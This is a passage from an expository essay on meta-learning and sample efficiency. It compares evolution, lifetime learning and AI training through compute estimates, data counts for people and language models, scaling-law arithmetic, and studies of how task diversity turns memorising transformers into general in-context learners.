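The theory also addresses a dopamine response that puzzled neuroscientists. In one task, monkeys chose between a left and a right target, only one of which gave juice, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. As soon as a monkey noticed the change at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before the monkey had tried it. A system that only strengthens rewarded actions wouldn't do this, but a prefrontal network that has learned how the task works could infer that the other target had also changed.

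Wang and colleagues aimed to reproduce patterns in the data rather than fit it closely, so the agreement is qualitative. Their model leaves out most of the brain's anatomy. The results also support the claim that fast learning happens in neural activity better than the claim about where that ability comes from, because a prefrontal network that evolution had largely wired in advance could show the same patterns.

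Evolution had to produce the dopamine system first, so there are three nested loops: evolution shapes the brain over generations, changes in connections train it over a lifetime, and its activity adapts to the situation at hand. Miconi (2023) built a small model with all three in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*.

His network has 70 neurons. In each trial it sees two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of signals and therefore 16 possible tasks, such as answering 1 only if both signals are 1. The loops work as follows:

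- Within a trial, the network's activity holds the first signal until the second arrives.
- Over a lifetime of 400 trials on one task, rewards change the network's connections.
- Over 1,000 generations, an evolution strategy adjusts the connections the network has at birth and how easily each one changes.

The strength of a connection is

W + Π × P

where W is its strength at birth and Π its capacity for change. Evolution sets both. P starts at zero and changes during life. The network occasionally disturbs its neurons at random, and if a disturbance precedes a good result, P changes so as to make the same activity more likely. Fitness depends on the errors in the last 100 trials, so it measures how well the network has learned by the end of its life.

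Miconi held out the task of deciding whether the two signals are the same. He also removed the opposite task, because a network that had evolved to solve it would only have needed to learn to reverse its answers. After evolving on the other 14 tasks, the network learned the held-out one within its lifetime. Before evolution, networks with the same learning rule hardly learned at all, so the rule needed suitable connections to work.

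Evolution took 1,000 generations of 500 networks with 400 trials each, or 200 million trials. The finished learner was still slow. A learner that knew the format of these tasks would need to see each of the four pairs only once, which takes about eight random trials. The held-out task also has the same format as the other 14. Miconi's experiment adds an evolved learner that changes its own connections on a new task, with no outside training algorithm.

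### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Researchers disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that pretraining is "our crappy evolution". Animals are born with a great deal built in, and nobody can rerun evolution to give a network the same start. Companies therefore train networks to imitate text from the internet, which gives the networks enough ability to learn from rewards later. Karpathy considers pretraining a crude substitute partly because it also fills the network with facts, which he suspects may make the network rely too much on memory.

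The size of the genome supports this last distinction. The 8-billion-weight language model used in ORBIT takes up 16 gigabytes, about 21 times as much as the human genome's 750 megabytes. Pretraining can store an encyclopedia in the model's weights, while evolution had to fit everything it passed on, including instructions for the rest of the body, into the genome.

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write before training begins, which specifies the network's design, the rule for updating its weights and the reward used to train it. Training then sets the weights. In the same way, he argues, the genome specifies a learning algorithm and some innate drives, and people learn the rest from a lifetime of experience. On this view, evolution corresponds to the programmers' work, and a human life to training rather than in-context learning.

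The genome is also too small to hold a list of learned weights, which fits this picture. But innate skills such as the burrowing of deer mice show that the genome contains more than a general learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts this for older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, but estimates that about 96% of the human brain's volume learns from scratch. In experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, a compact set of rules produced networks that could recognise pictures without training. This weakens any argument that the cortex must learn from scratch because the genome is too small.

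Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution's steps differ in kind from those of AI training. A brain goes through an enormous number of learning steps in one lifetime, after which evolution makes one small change to the genome and nearly everything the brain learned is lost. In his view, human abilities grew suddenly when culture let people pass on much more of what they had learned. Ordinary AI training keeps the result of every step in the weights, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump from it.

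Pope's contrast fits pretraining well but meta-training less well. RL² discards almost everything it learned about one slot machine when it moves to the next, just as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. The main remaining difference from evolution is that gradients guide RL²'s outer loop.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a slow outer loop is useful because it corrects the errors of a fast inner one. A fast learner has to rely on stand-ins for what matters, such as pain for injury. These stand-ins can be wrong, and a clever learner may then get better at pursuing the wrong thing. An outer loop that judges only final results, such as survival, removes these learners. He sees the same arrangement in business, where managers can plan much faster than a market can select, but bankruptcy eventually ends bad plans.

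DiscoRL is similar, since its outer loop evaluates the learning rule by the rewards that agents earn. But this protection lasts only while the outer loop runs and the environment stays the same. For example, sweetness was once a good guide to nutritious food, and people still like sugar now that it is cheap and plentiful.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), estimated what it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. They assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution. A very simple model of a neuron requires about 1,000 operations per simulated second. To fit a billion years into one, the computer would have to perform

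10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37

operations per second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44. Over a year, that comes to between about 10^38 and 10^51 operations in total.

Ajeya Cotra used similar calculations in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She wanted to forecast when training an AI system with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution would become affordable. Several of her estimates rest on neural networks. Three others start from biology:

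| Anchor | What it counts | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to adulthood | 10^24 |
| Genome | Training as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, with years of experience per example | 10^33 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems over a billion years | 10^41 |

The lifetime figure assumes a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution figure assumes that 10^21 animals, most of them tiny, were alive at any time over somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, each performing about 10^4 operations per second. As a rough check on the genome figure, multiplying the lifetime figure by 750 million bytes gives just under 10^33 operations. Cotra weighted the lifetime anchor at 5% and the other two at 10% each, with most of the remaining weight on the estimates based on neural networks.

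By these figures, evolution used 10^17 times as much computation as one human lifetime. For comparison, the Adaptive Agent trained for about 70 million times as many steps as the 1,800 it gets on a puzzle. But the evolution figure includes the computation of every beetle and worm, most of which contributed nothing to the human brain. Engineers could also skip much of what evolution had to select for, such as resistance to disease.

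The true figure could be higher. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in 2022 that Cotra counts the computation in nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world around them. Animals evolved in an environment that already existed, whereas a simulation must calculate the weather, the food and the predators in enough detail to make intelligence worthwhile.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss why we can't infer from our own history how many attempts evolution normally needs to produce intelligent life. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would see a history in which evolution succeeded. Crows and octopuses developed complex learning largely independently, which suggests that some of the steps toward intelligence were not very unlikely, but this evidence doesn't apply to steps that came before their last common ancestor.

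Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the computation evolution used has no fixed relation to what engineers will need, because they will use different methods. He compares the approach to predicting when advanced AI will arrive from the brain's 20-watt power consumption. His argument undermines the use of the biological figures as forecasts, but not as estimates of what evolution used. Even Cotra treated the evolution anchor mainly as a rough upper limit.

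Later developments have favoured shorter routes, and in 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lifetime figure. GPT-4 did not have the effect Cotra was trying to forecast, so training a network with a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself.

She had also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months. Over six years, that would cut the computation 512-fold instead of four- to eightfold. Even if the same reduction applied to rerunning evolution, 10^41 operations would fall only to 2 × 10^38. That is still about 400 billion times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of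 2025.

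## People and language models compared by the data they use

By adulthood, a person has heard and read perhaps 200 million words. Companies train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) to argue that AI companies may have made little progress on sample efficiency. He attributes the improvement in models mainly to more and better training data.

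Patel gives two examples from outside language. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are counted.

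### Checking the numbers

Patel gets 200 million words by assuming 2,000 words an hour over the roughly 100,000 waking hours in eighteen years. The arithmetic is right, but the hourly rate may be too high. In a 2017 study, Gilkerson and colleagues recorded the speech around young children and found a few million adult words a year, whereas Patel's rate gives 11 million. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, assume 100 million words by age 13, compared with 144 million at Patel's rate. Older children also read and go to school, so counts from toddlers probably understate the total. If Patel's figure is two or three times too high, the gap between people and language models is larger than he claims.

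The figure for models is less certain because the leading companies don't publish how much data they use. Meta reported 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, which is 75,000 times a person's 200 million words, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, which is 180,000 times. Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold, but that would require about 200 trillion tokens.

Patel's claim about driving holds for Tesla. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's software. At 30 miles an hour, that is some 330 million hours, or nearly 4,000 times the waking hours in 16 years. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads amount to less than 100 times those waking hours. Patel's range fits Waymo only if the count includes the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation.

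In August 2026, news outlets reported that babies still learn language better than AI, but the reports did not rest on a new study. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a magazine feature based on interviews with researchers. Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist interviewed for the feature, says toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, which takes one to three years at Patel's rate. He adds that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would produce only nonsense after training on 30 million words.

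Results from experiments with small amounts of data are more mixed. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, BabyLM showed that transformers can learn syntax from about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered. They have not similarly learned to understand the physical world from the amount of data a child gets. In EgoBabyVLM, a test from Meta and three universities, models that handle both pictures and text did worse than expected on about 1,000 hours of video from head cameras worn by young children.

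A Princeton project trained models on recordings from the first 1,000 days of children's lives. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* reports that the results were modest until the researchers let the models replay short pieces of audio, an idea borrowed from how human memory consolidates. The models then learned to recognise speech sounds and later thousands of words. They were still far behind a three-year-old, because recognising a word is much easier than using it in a sentence. But the improvement came from making better use of the same recordings, which suggests that part of the gap lies in the training method.

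### Evolved priors

Evolution produced the newborn brain through a very long outer loop, so one could argue that its data belongs in the human total. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold trained weights and that evolution more likely supplied good settings and loss functions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, finds evolved priors a plausible explanation for some skills but not others. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he says they could explain sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and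 these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concludes that people may simply have a better learning algorithm.

This argument makes a prior specific to algebra or programming very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a general one. People can use an evolved sense of space to learn geometry, and evolved assumptions about cause and effect to learn programming. Evolution may also have produced a better learning algorithm, just as RL²'s outer loop produced both a prior and a way of learning.

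Sutskever suggests that evolution may have built a value function into people, giving them a way to judge how well they are doing before the final result is known. A teenager learning to drive notices at once that the car is drifting. In the simplest way of training language models to reason, the model gets a grade only after it has finished a solution, which may take thousands of steps. Sutskever also recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever takes this as a hint that emotions are part of the human value function, though one remembered case is weak evidence. Simple emotions would fit into a genome much more easily than a trained network would. Sutskever also thinks a value function only speeds up learning that would be possible without it, so it may explain only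 part of the gap.

### Sight, hearing and choosing what to learn

Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the amount of this visual data with the amount of text used to train a language model. In Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, he assumes that a model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At two megabytes of visual information per second, that comes to 115 terabytes, which he rounds to about 100. The assumed rate is reasonable, since Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements on guinea pigs, that each human retina sends about 1.25 megabytes per second.

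By this count, the child has received more data than the model. But most of what the eye sends is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and nobody knows how many bytes of vision are equivalent to one word. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. By his figures, models still train on about 100 to 10,000 times as much.

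People blind from birth provide a better test of whether sensory data explains human learning than any conversion from bytes to tokens. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet blind people are not far behind on tasks that don't require sight. This suggests that visual data is not the main reason people learn so well. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes the same point about deaf and blind people, who he says do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

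Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. This is less convincing than the case of blindness, because signs are words too, and a deaf child with fluent signing parents may get about as much language as a hearing child. The evidence from blindness shows that a person can do without most sensory data, but not that the remaining senses contribute little.

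Children may also get more from each observation because they choose what to observe. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents this as the view of the psychologist Caroline Rowland. Children point at things, crawl towards them, put them in their mouths, and adjust what they do next based on what they have just learned.

In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one number lies above or below it. With randomly chosen numbers, finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about a million examples. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs 20. Gwern agrees that choosing examples could in principle explain the whole gap, but he finds that the things children actually choose to look at are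 not especially informative, since toddlers explore randomly rather than asking the best possible question each time.

### Larger models

Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same loss. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that the largest language models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is about 20 times as large. This difference in size alone might explain why people need so little data.

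The standard formula for this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 published a study known as Chinchilla, after the model they built. They fitted the results of many training runs with

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss on new text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the uncertainty about the next token that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

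Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget raises N by 1% and lowers D by 1%. The size term then falls by about α percent of its value, and the data term rises by about β percent of its value. At the best split between size and data, the two changes cancel:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the loss above E is

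(1 + β/α) × B / D^β

Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same loss as before if

B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

which means that

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel gives "~10". In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data and got α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37, which give a factor of about 7.

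If N grows only k-fold, the remaining size term has to stay in the calculation, and the factor becomes (1 + (β/α) × (1 − k^−α))^(1/β). With the original exponents:

| Increase in weights | Reduction in data for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times |

A language model the size of the brain would need between a fifth and a quarter of the data. Even an infinitely large model would only narrow a 75,000-fold gap to about 9,000-fold. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

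The calculation assumes that the developer started with the best split between weights and data. Many companies train smaller models for longer because small models are cheaper to run, and these models have more to gain from extra weights. If a model has an eighth of the optimal number of weights and trains on eight times the optimal amount of data, unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 140. This probably matters little for the models Patel has in mind, because five trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens come to 20 tokens per weight, close to the usual rule of thumb for the best split.

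The formula has more serious limits when applied to people. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most about 16 billion weights, all trained with one kind of recipe. It implies an upper limit on the savings because it adds separate terms for size and data, and nobody has tested this form at the size of a brain. A different training method could also change the constants. For example, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text.

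The formula also measures loss in predicting the next token. People are bad at this, and language models from 2022 were already better. A person can become fluent without ever reaching a leading model's loss, so the amount of data a model needs to reach that loss differs from the amount it would need to match the person's fluency. Small differences in loss may also accompany large differences in what a model can do. Finally, the formula covers the data used to make the model but has no term for how many examples the finished model needs on a new task.

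### A new skill or a whole upbringing

That last point is also an objection to Patel's comparison as a whole. In the Hacker News discussion *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026), one commenter argues that a person who learns a new programming language already has decades of experience, so the equivalent for a model is in-context learning, which can work with a handful of examples or just one. The commenter says models learn new programming languages this way without trouble. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra even needed fewer actions than people did.

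Patel's answer doesn't depend on how one measures the data a person receives in childhood. He says that even after pretraining, companies need hundreds of experts to teach a model each additional skill. The experts write sample solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. A student may do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model in training makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

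Models need many attempts to learn a new skill partly because they learn so little from each one. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information available in two kinds of training. Late in pretraining, each token of text still provides about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning with a single pass-or-fail grade, the model gets at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million. Grades for partial success would raise these limits, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a forum post.

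Patel and the commenter describe different ways of adding a skill. A language whose rules fit in a manual can be put in a model's context, but a skill that takes years of practice mostly has to be trained into the weights. Patel's evidence is also indirect. Job advertisements and the revenue of data companies show how much training data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to match one competent worker. A direct test would teach the same new skill to a pretrained model and an educated person, and count the examples each needs to reach the same level.

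### Games without familiar cues

Around the time of Patel's essay, another author published a detailed case for the opposite view, that most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair. The case starts with human priors. Dubey and colleagues tested these in 2018 with a platform game in which players use ladders, collect a key and avoid monsters. Someone who has never seen the game can still guess what most of these objects do. The researchers made versions without such clues:

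- Plain blocks replaced the meaningful objects.
- Distracting blocks made it harder to see which objects mattered.
- Background patterns hid which surfaces and ladders the player could use.
- Things that worked alike no longer looked alike.
- The whole picture was rotated by 90 degrees, so gravity pulled sideways.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main clues about objects together, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. A reinforcement learning agent was tested on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding what objects were or what they could be used for hardly affected it, because it had never used those clues, but it did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

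In the experiment, familiar clues made people more than ten times faster at this game. It didn't measure how fast people would learn with no prior at all, because even in the hardest version they still knew about space, cause and effect, and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A factor of ten is much smaller than the factors Patel is trying to explain, though priors may matter much more for other tasks.

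The same author's other main argument is about model-based reinforcement learning. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, starts each Atari game with random weights. As it plays, it learns a model that predicts the results of its actions. Before each move, it tries a few promising actions in the model and picks the best. It also revisits old experience and uses its improved predictions to learn more from it.

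On a standard Atari test, EfficientZero V2 gets 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.43 times the human level, on a scale where random play counts as zero, and its median was 1.29 times. When Duan and colleagues proposed RL², the best Atari system needed nearly 40 days of play to master a game. EfficientZero V2 cut most of that playing time without any meta-training, by doing much more computation for each step of real play.

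EfficientZero V2's average score includes some large failures. It beat people on 15 of 26 games, but in Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. It does best in games with frequent rewards and worst in games that require long exploration, where it helps to know already what a clue or a door is for.

Language models do not yet train this way on a large scale. Companies mostly reward them for whole attempts, without giving them a separate model of the world to practise in. The author therefore expects that when companies add such methods, the gap will shrink but training will take more computation per example. On this view, the gap is no reason to expect a discovery that cuts both data and computation by several orders of magnitude.

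### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes, who believes that the brain uses much better algorithms than today's AI, accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. For a fair comparison, he proposes giving any general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, through virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving. He says no known algorithm would end up driving like a person. He argues that if one could, someone would have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

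The opposing author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but thinks computer size is also a major obstacle. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than 1,000 times that memory and about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. But two years of driving is several hundred times as much as 30 hours, and it replaces the 18 years of general experience with practice at the task itself. Even if the prediction is right, it would not show whether an algorithm can pass Byrnes's test.

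Byrnes also rejects the argument that replay and imagined practice make AI's data use more like people's. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go system, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest in its own model, he would consider the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns. People can rehearse in their heads too, but they pay little attention to their surroundings while doing it. Rehearsal therefore takes the place of new experience and is limited by the same waking hours.

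This is a good objection to equating EfficientZero's two hours with a person's. It matters less to someone who only wants to know how much real-world data a machine needs.

### Why inefficient training can still pay

Patel doesn't conclude that AI companies are wasting their money. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer, nobody would pay for that education, because it would produce one developer who could work on one project at a time. But a model trained once on the same programs can work in billions of sessions. This is the amortisation in the break-even formula, with a very large number of tasks.

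Heavy use can offset a gap of several hundred thousand times between the data used to train a model and the data a person takes in. In a rough calculation, someone who takes in 200 million words before starting a career and then works 80,000 hours has had 2,500 words of preparation for each hour of work. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens and used for 10 billion sessions has trained on 10,000 tokens per session. If each session replaces an hour of work, the model matches the person's ratio after 40 billion sessions. This calculation leaves out the person's other senses and what people learn on the job.

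The calculation works only if the training covered the tasks that come up in the sessions. Patel thinks much office work consists of common tasks that companies can add to the training data one by one. Other jobs regularly bring up problems unlike anything in the data, and he counts software engineering among them. On such a problem, a worker who needs few examples keeps an advantage, no matter how many sessions the model's training is spread across.

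## How many and how varied the training tasks must be

A network trained on ten tasks can do well on them in two ways. It can store ten solutions and use the first few examples to recognise which task it is facing, or it can learn a method for working out a solution from the examples. Both kinds of network look like fast learners on the training tasks, but the first kind has no stored solution for an eleventh task. The kind that training produces depends on the number and variety of tasks, the size of the network, and the length of training.

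### Baxter's theory

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) gives a mathematical account of how training on many tasks can produce a useful prior. In Baxter's model, the prior is a hypothesis space, the set of functions the learner can consider. Usually a person chooses this space. Baxter's outer loop instead receives n tasks with m examples each and picks, from a family of spaces, the one whose functions best fit all n tasks.

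The theory rests on these assumptions:

- The training tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and new tasks come from the same distribution.
- The examples of each task are independent draws too.
- For good results, the family must include a space with good solutions to most of the tasks, and the learner must be able to find it.

The best-known result is for a network with one part that all tasks share and a small separate output part for each task. The number of examples needed per task is roughly

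m = a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the shared part were already known, and it grows with the number of weights in one output part. The quantity b measures the complexity of the shared part and grows with its number of weights. Counting weights shows where the formula comes from. The n output parts and the shared part have n × a + b weights in all, and the total number of examples has to be roughly proportional to that. Dividing by n gives the number per task.

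With a = 100 and b = 100,000, and leaving out constant factors, the formula gives:

| Training tasks | Examples per task | Examples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 |

The saving is this large only because the tasks have so much in common. If a were 100,000 and b only 100, training on 1,000 tasks together would save about 0.1% of the examples.

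The formula gives the number of examples needed to do well on the n training tasks themselves. Baxter's theorem requires on the order of b training tasks, here 100,000, for the shared part to suit new tasks as well. At 101 examples each, that is 10.1 million examples, after which a new task needs only about 100. Without this training, each new task would need 100,100, so the examples saved equal those used in training after 101 new tasks.

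Baxter could not show that so many training tasks are necessary, and in practice far fewer may be enough. In a 1998 experiment, he and Peter Bartlett trained a network on 400 Japanese characters. Although the features it learned had several hundred thousand weights, they also worked for about 2,600 other characters.

*Learning Model Bias*, a paper Baxter wrote in the mid-1990s and posted online in 2019, gives a small example of what a network can fail to learn from a single task. The inputs were strings of ten zeros and ones, with between one and four ones, and the correct answer depended only on the number of ones. A network trained on one such task with 131 examples solved it perfectly, but its shared part did not separate strings with two, three and four ones from one another, because the task did not require it. With 13 training tasks and 31 examples of each, the shared part separated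 all four groups perfectly.

Baxter's guarantee is about the average error over the task distribution. If the best functions in the chosen space have an average error of 2%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 20%. The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the distribution that produced the training tasks, so it doesn't apply to a fair coin after training on biased ones, however many there were.

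### When a transformer stops reproducing its training tasks

Baxter's theory gives numbers of tasks that are sufficient, but doesn't describe what gradient training does with fewer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers.

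Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its target is w · x plus noise with variance 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs and predicts each target from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers drew M values of w at random, and every training sequence used one of them, with new inputs and noise.

Two strategies serve for comparison. A perfect memoriser knows the M lists and averages them, giving list i a weight proportional to

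exp(−E(i) / 2σ²)

where E(i) is its squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression allows for every possible list and estimates

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

from the inputs X and targets y. The memoriser is optimal on the training tasks, and ridge regression is optimal on new tasks from the full distribution. The memoriser does badly on new tasks even with many stored lists. By a rough calculation, the closest of 32,768 random lists still differs enough from a typical new one to add an error about three times the variance of the noise.

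The main transformer had eight layers and represented each item with 128 numbers. It was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks, it gradually behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the memoriser on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression and worse at new tasks, but from 32,768 tasks on it had the opposite effect. Even the shortest runs with 32,768 tasks trained the network on each task about 3,900 times, and it didn't specialise in those tasks.

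A smaller transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers per item, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as memorisation took over. The training time before this turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks delayed it about twice as long. Above the threshold there was no turning point, even in runs four times as long.

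This qualifies the earlier account of meta-trained networks as Bayesian learners. A perfectly trained network would use exactly the M training tasks as its prior, so it would fail on new ones. The transformer solved new tasks because it had not reached that optimum.

Limited storage is probably part of the reason. The main transformer had eight times as many weights as the small one, by the usual way of counting them, and its threshold was also eight times as high. But making the main transformer wider did not raise its threshold further. The network also beat a memoriser whose stored lists were each blurred by the best possible amount, so it was not simply memorising imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues suspect that gradient training itself favours simpler solutions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did lower the threshold, though it also made the predictions worse.

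### From memorising to general learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar change with images. They made each task from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with a random matrix and shuffling which digit got which label. A scrambled seven no longer looks like a seven and may have the label 2, so a network facing a new task has to learn from the labelled examples in its input. Their transformer predicted each label from up to 99 earlier examples.

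The network's behaviour went through three stages as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it answered correctly from the first image because it had memorised the tasks. With more, it improved as it saw more images in a sequence, but only on tasks from training, which it was learning to recognise. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scramblings, and even on images of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

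Near the transition, the outcome depended on chance. In a test that trained a narrower transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, some runs with about 6,000 tasks produced memorising networks and others produced general learners. With many more tasks, every run produced a general learner. A developer who trains only once near the transition could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether the method works.

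Kirsch and colleagues also tested a transformer trained only on MNIST tasks with several collections of images. Each has ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. The accuracies after 99 examples were:

| Images | Gradient training on the 99 examples | Meta-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 51% | 62% |
| KMNIST Japanese characters | 38% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 15% | 19% |
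| SVHN house numbers | 10% | 15% |

The gradient-trained network went through the examples only once, so ordinary training could do better with 99 images. The transformer had still learned something that worked on images other than digits, but it was barely better than guessing on photographs and house numbers.

Adding tasks can also make training harder. With many tasks, the network made almost no progress for about 35,000 updates, then suddenly improved. More tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs were still on it when they reached their limit of 50,000 updates. With larger batches, the plateau lasted fewer updates, but the network trained on more tasks in total before improving. The plateau disappeared when part of every batch used the same labelling, which gave the network something easy to memorise first, and it still went on to learn the general method. For a fixed amount of training,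 starting with less variety may therefore be better, as OpenAI did when it gradually widened the range of simulated physics for its robot hand.

Kirsch and colleagues needed a large enough network for general learning, while a larger network in the other study could need more tasks before it stopped memorising. These findings are compatible because a network must be large enough to carry out a learning method, but every increase in size also lets it store more tasks. In the image experiments, the amount of memory available for the current task predicted success better than the number of weights. A recurrent network with a small memory reached only 25% accuracy on MNIST.

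The thresholds of 8,192 and 32,768 changed with the network, the training and the tasks, so neither is a general minimum. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text, as Raventós and colleagues point out, so these numbers can't be applied directly to language models.

More recent work shows that the training method matters as well as the number of tasks. In 2026, Nakhaei and colleagues trained simulated robots on recordings from only 20 tasks. They report that the robots adapted better to unseen tasks when the network that identifies the task was also trained to help predict several steps ahead. Earlier methods mainly trained that network to tell the training tasks apart, which it can do without learning how they differ.

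Their mathematical analysis suggests why this matters. If rewards are at most 1 per step and later rewards count for 1% less with each step, the largest possible total is 100. An error of 0.001 in the predicted probabilities of what happens next can then change the estimated total by up to 9.9.

### Why the number of tasks can grow exponentially

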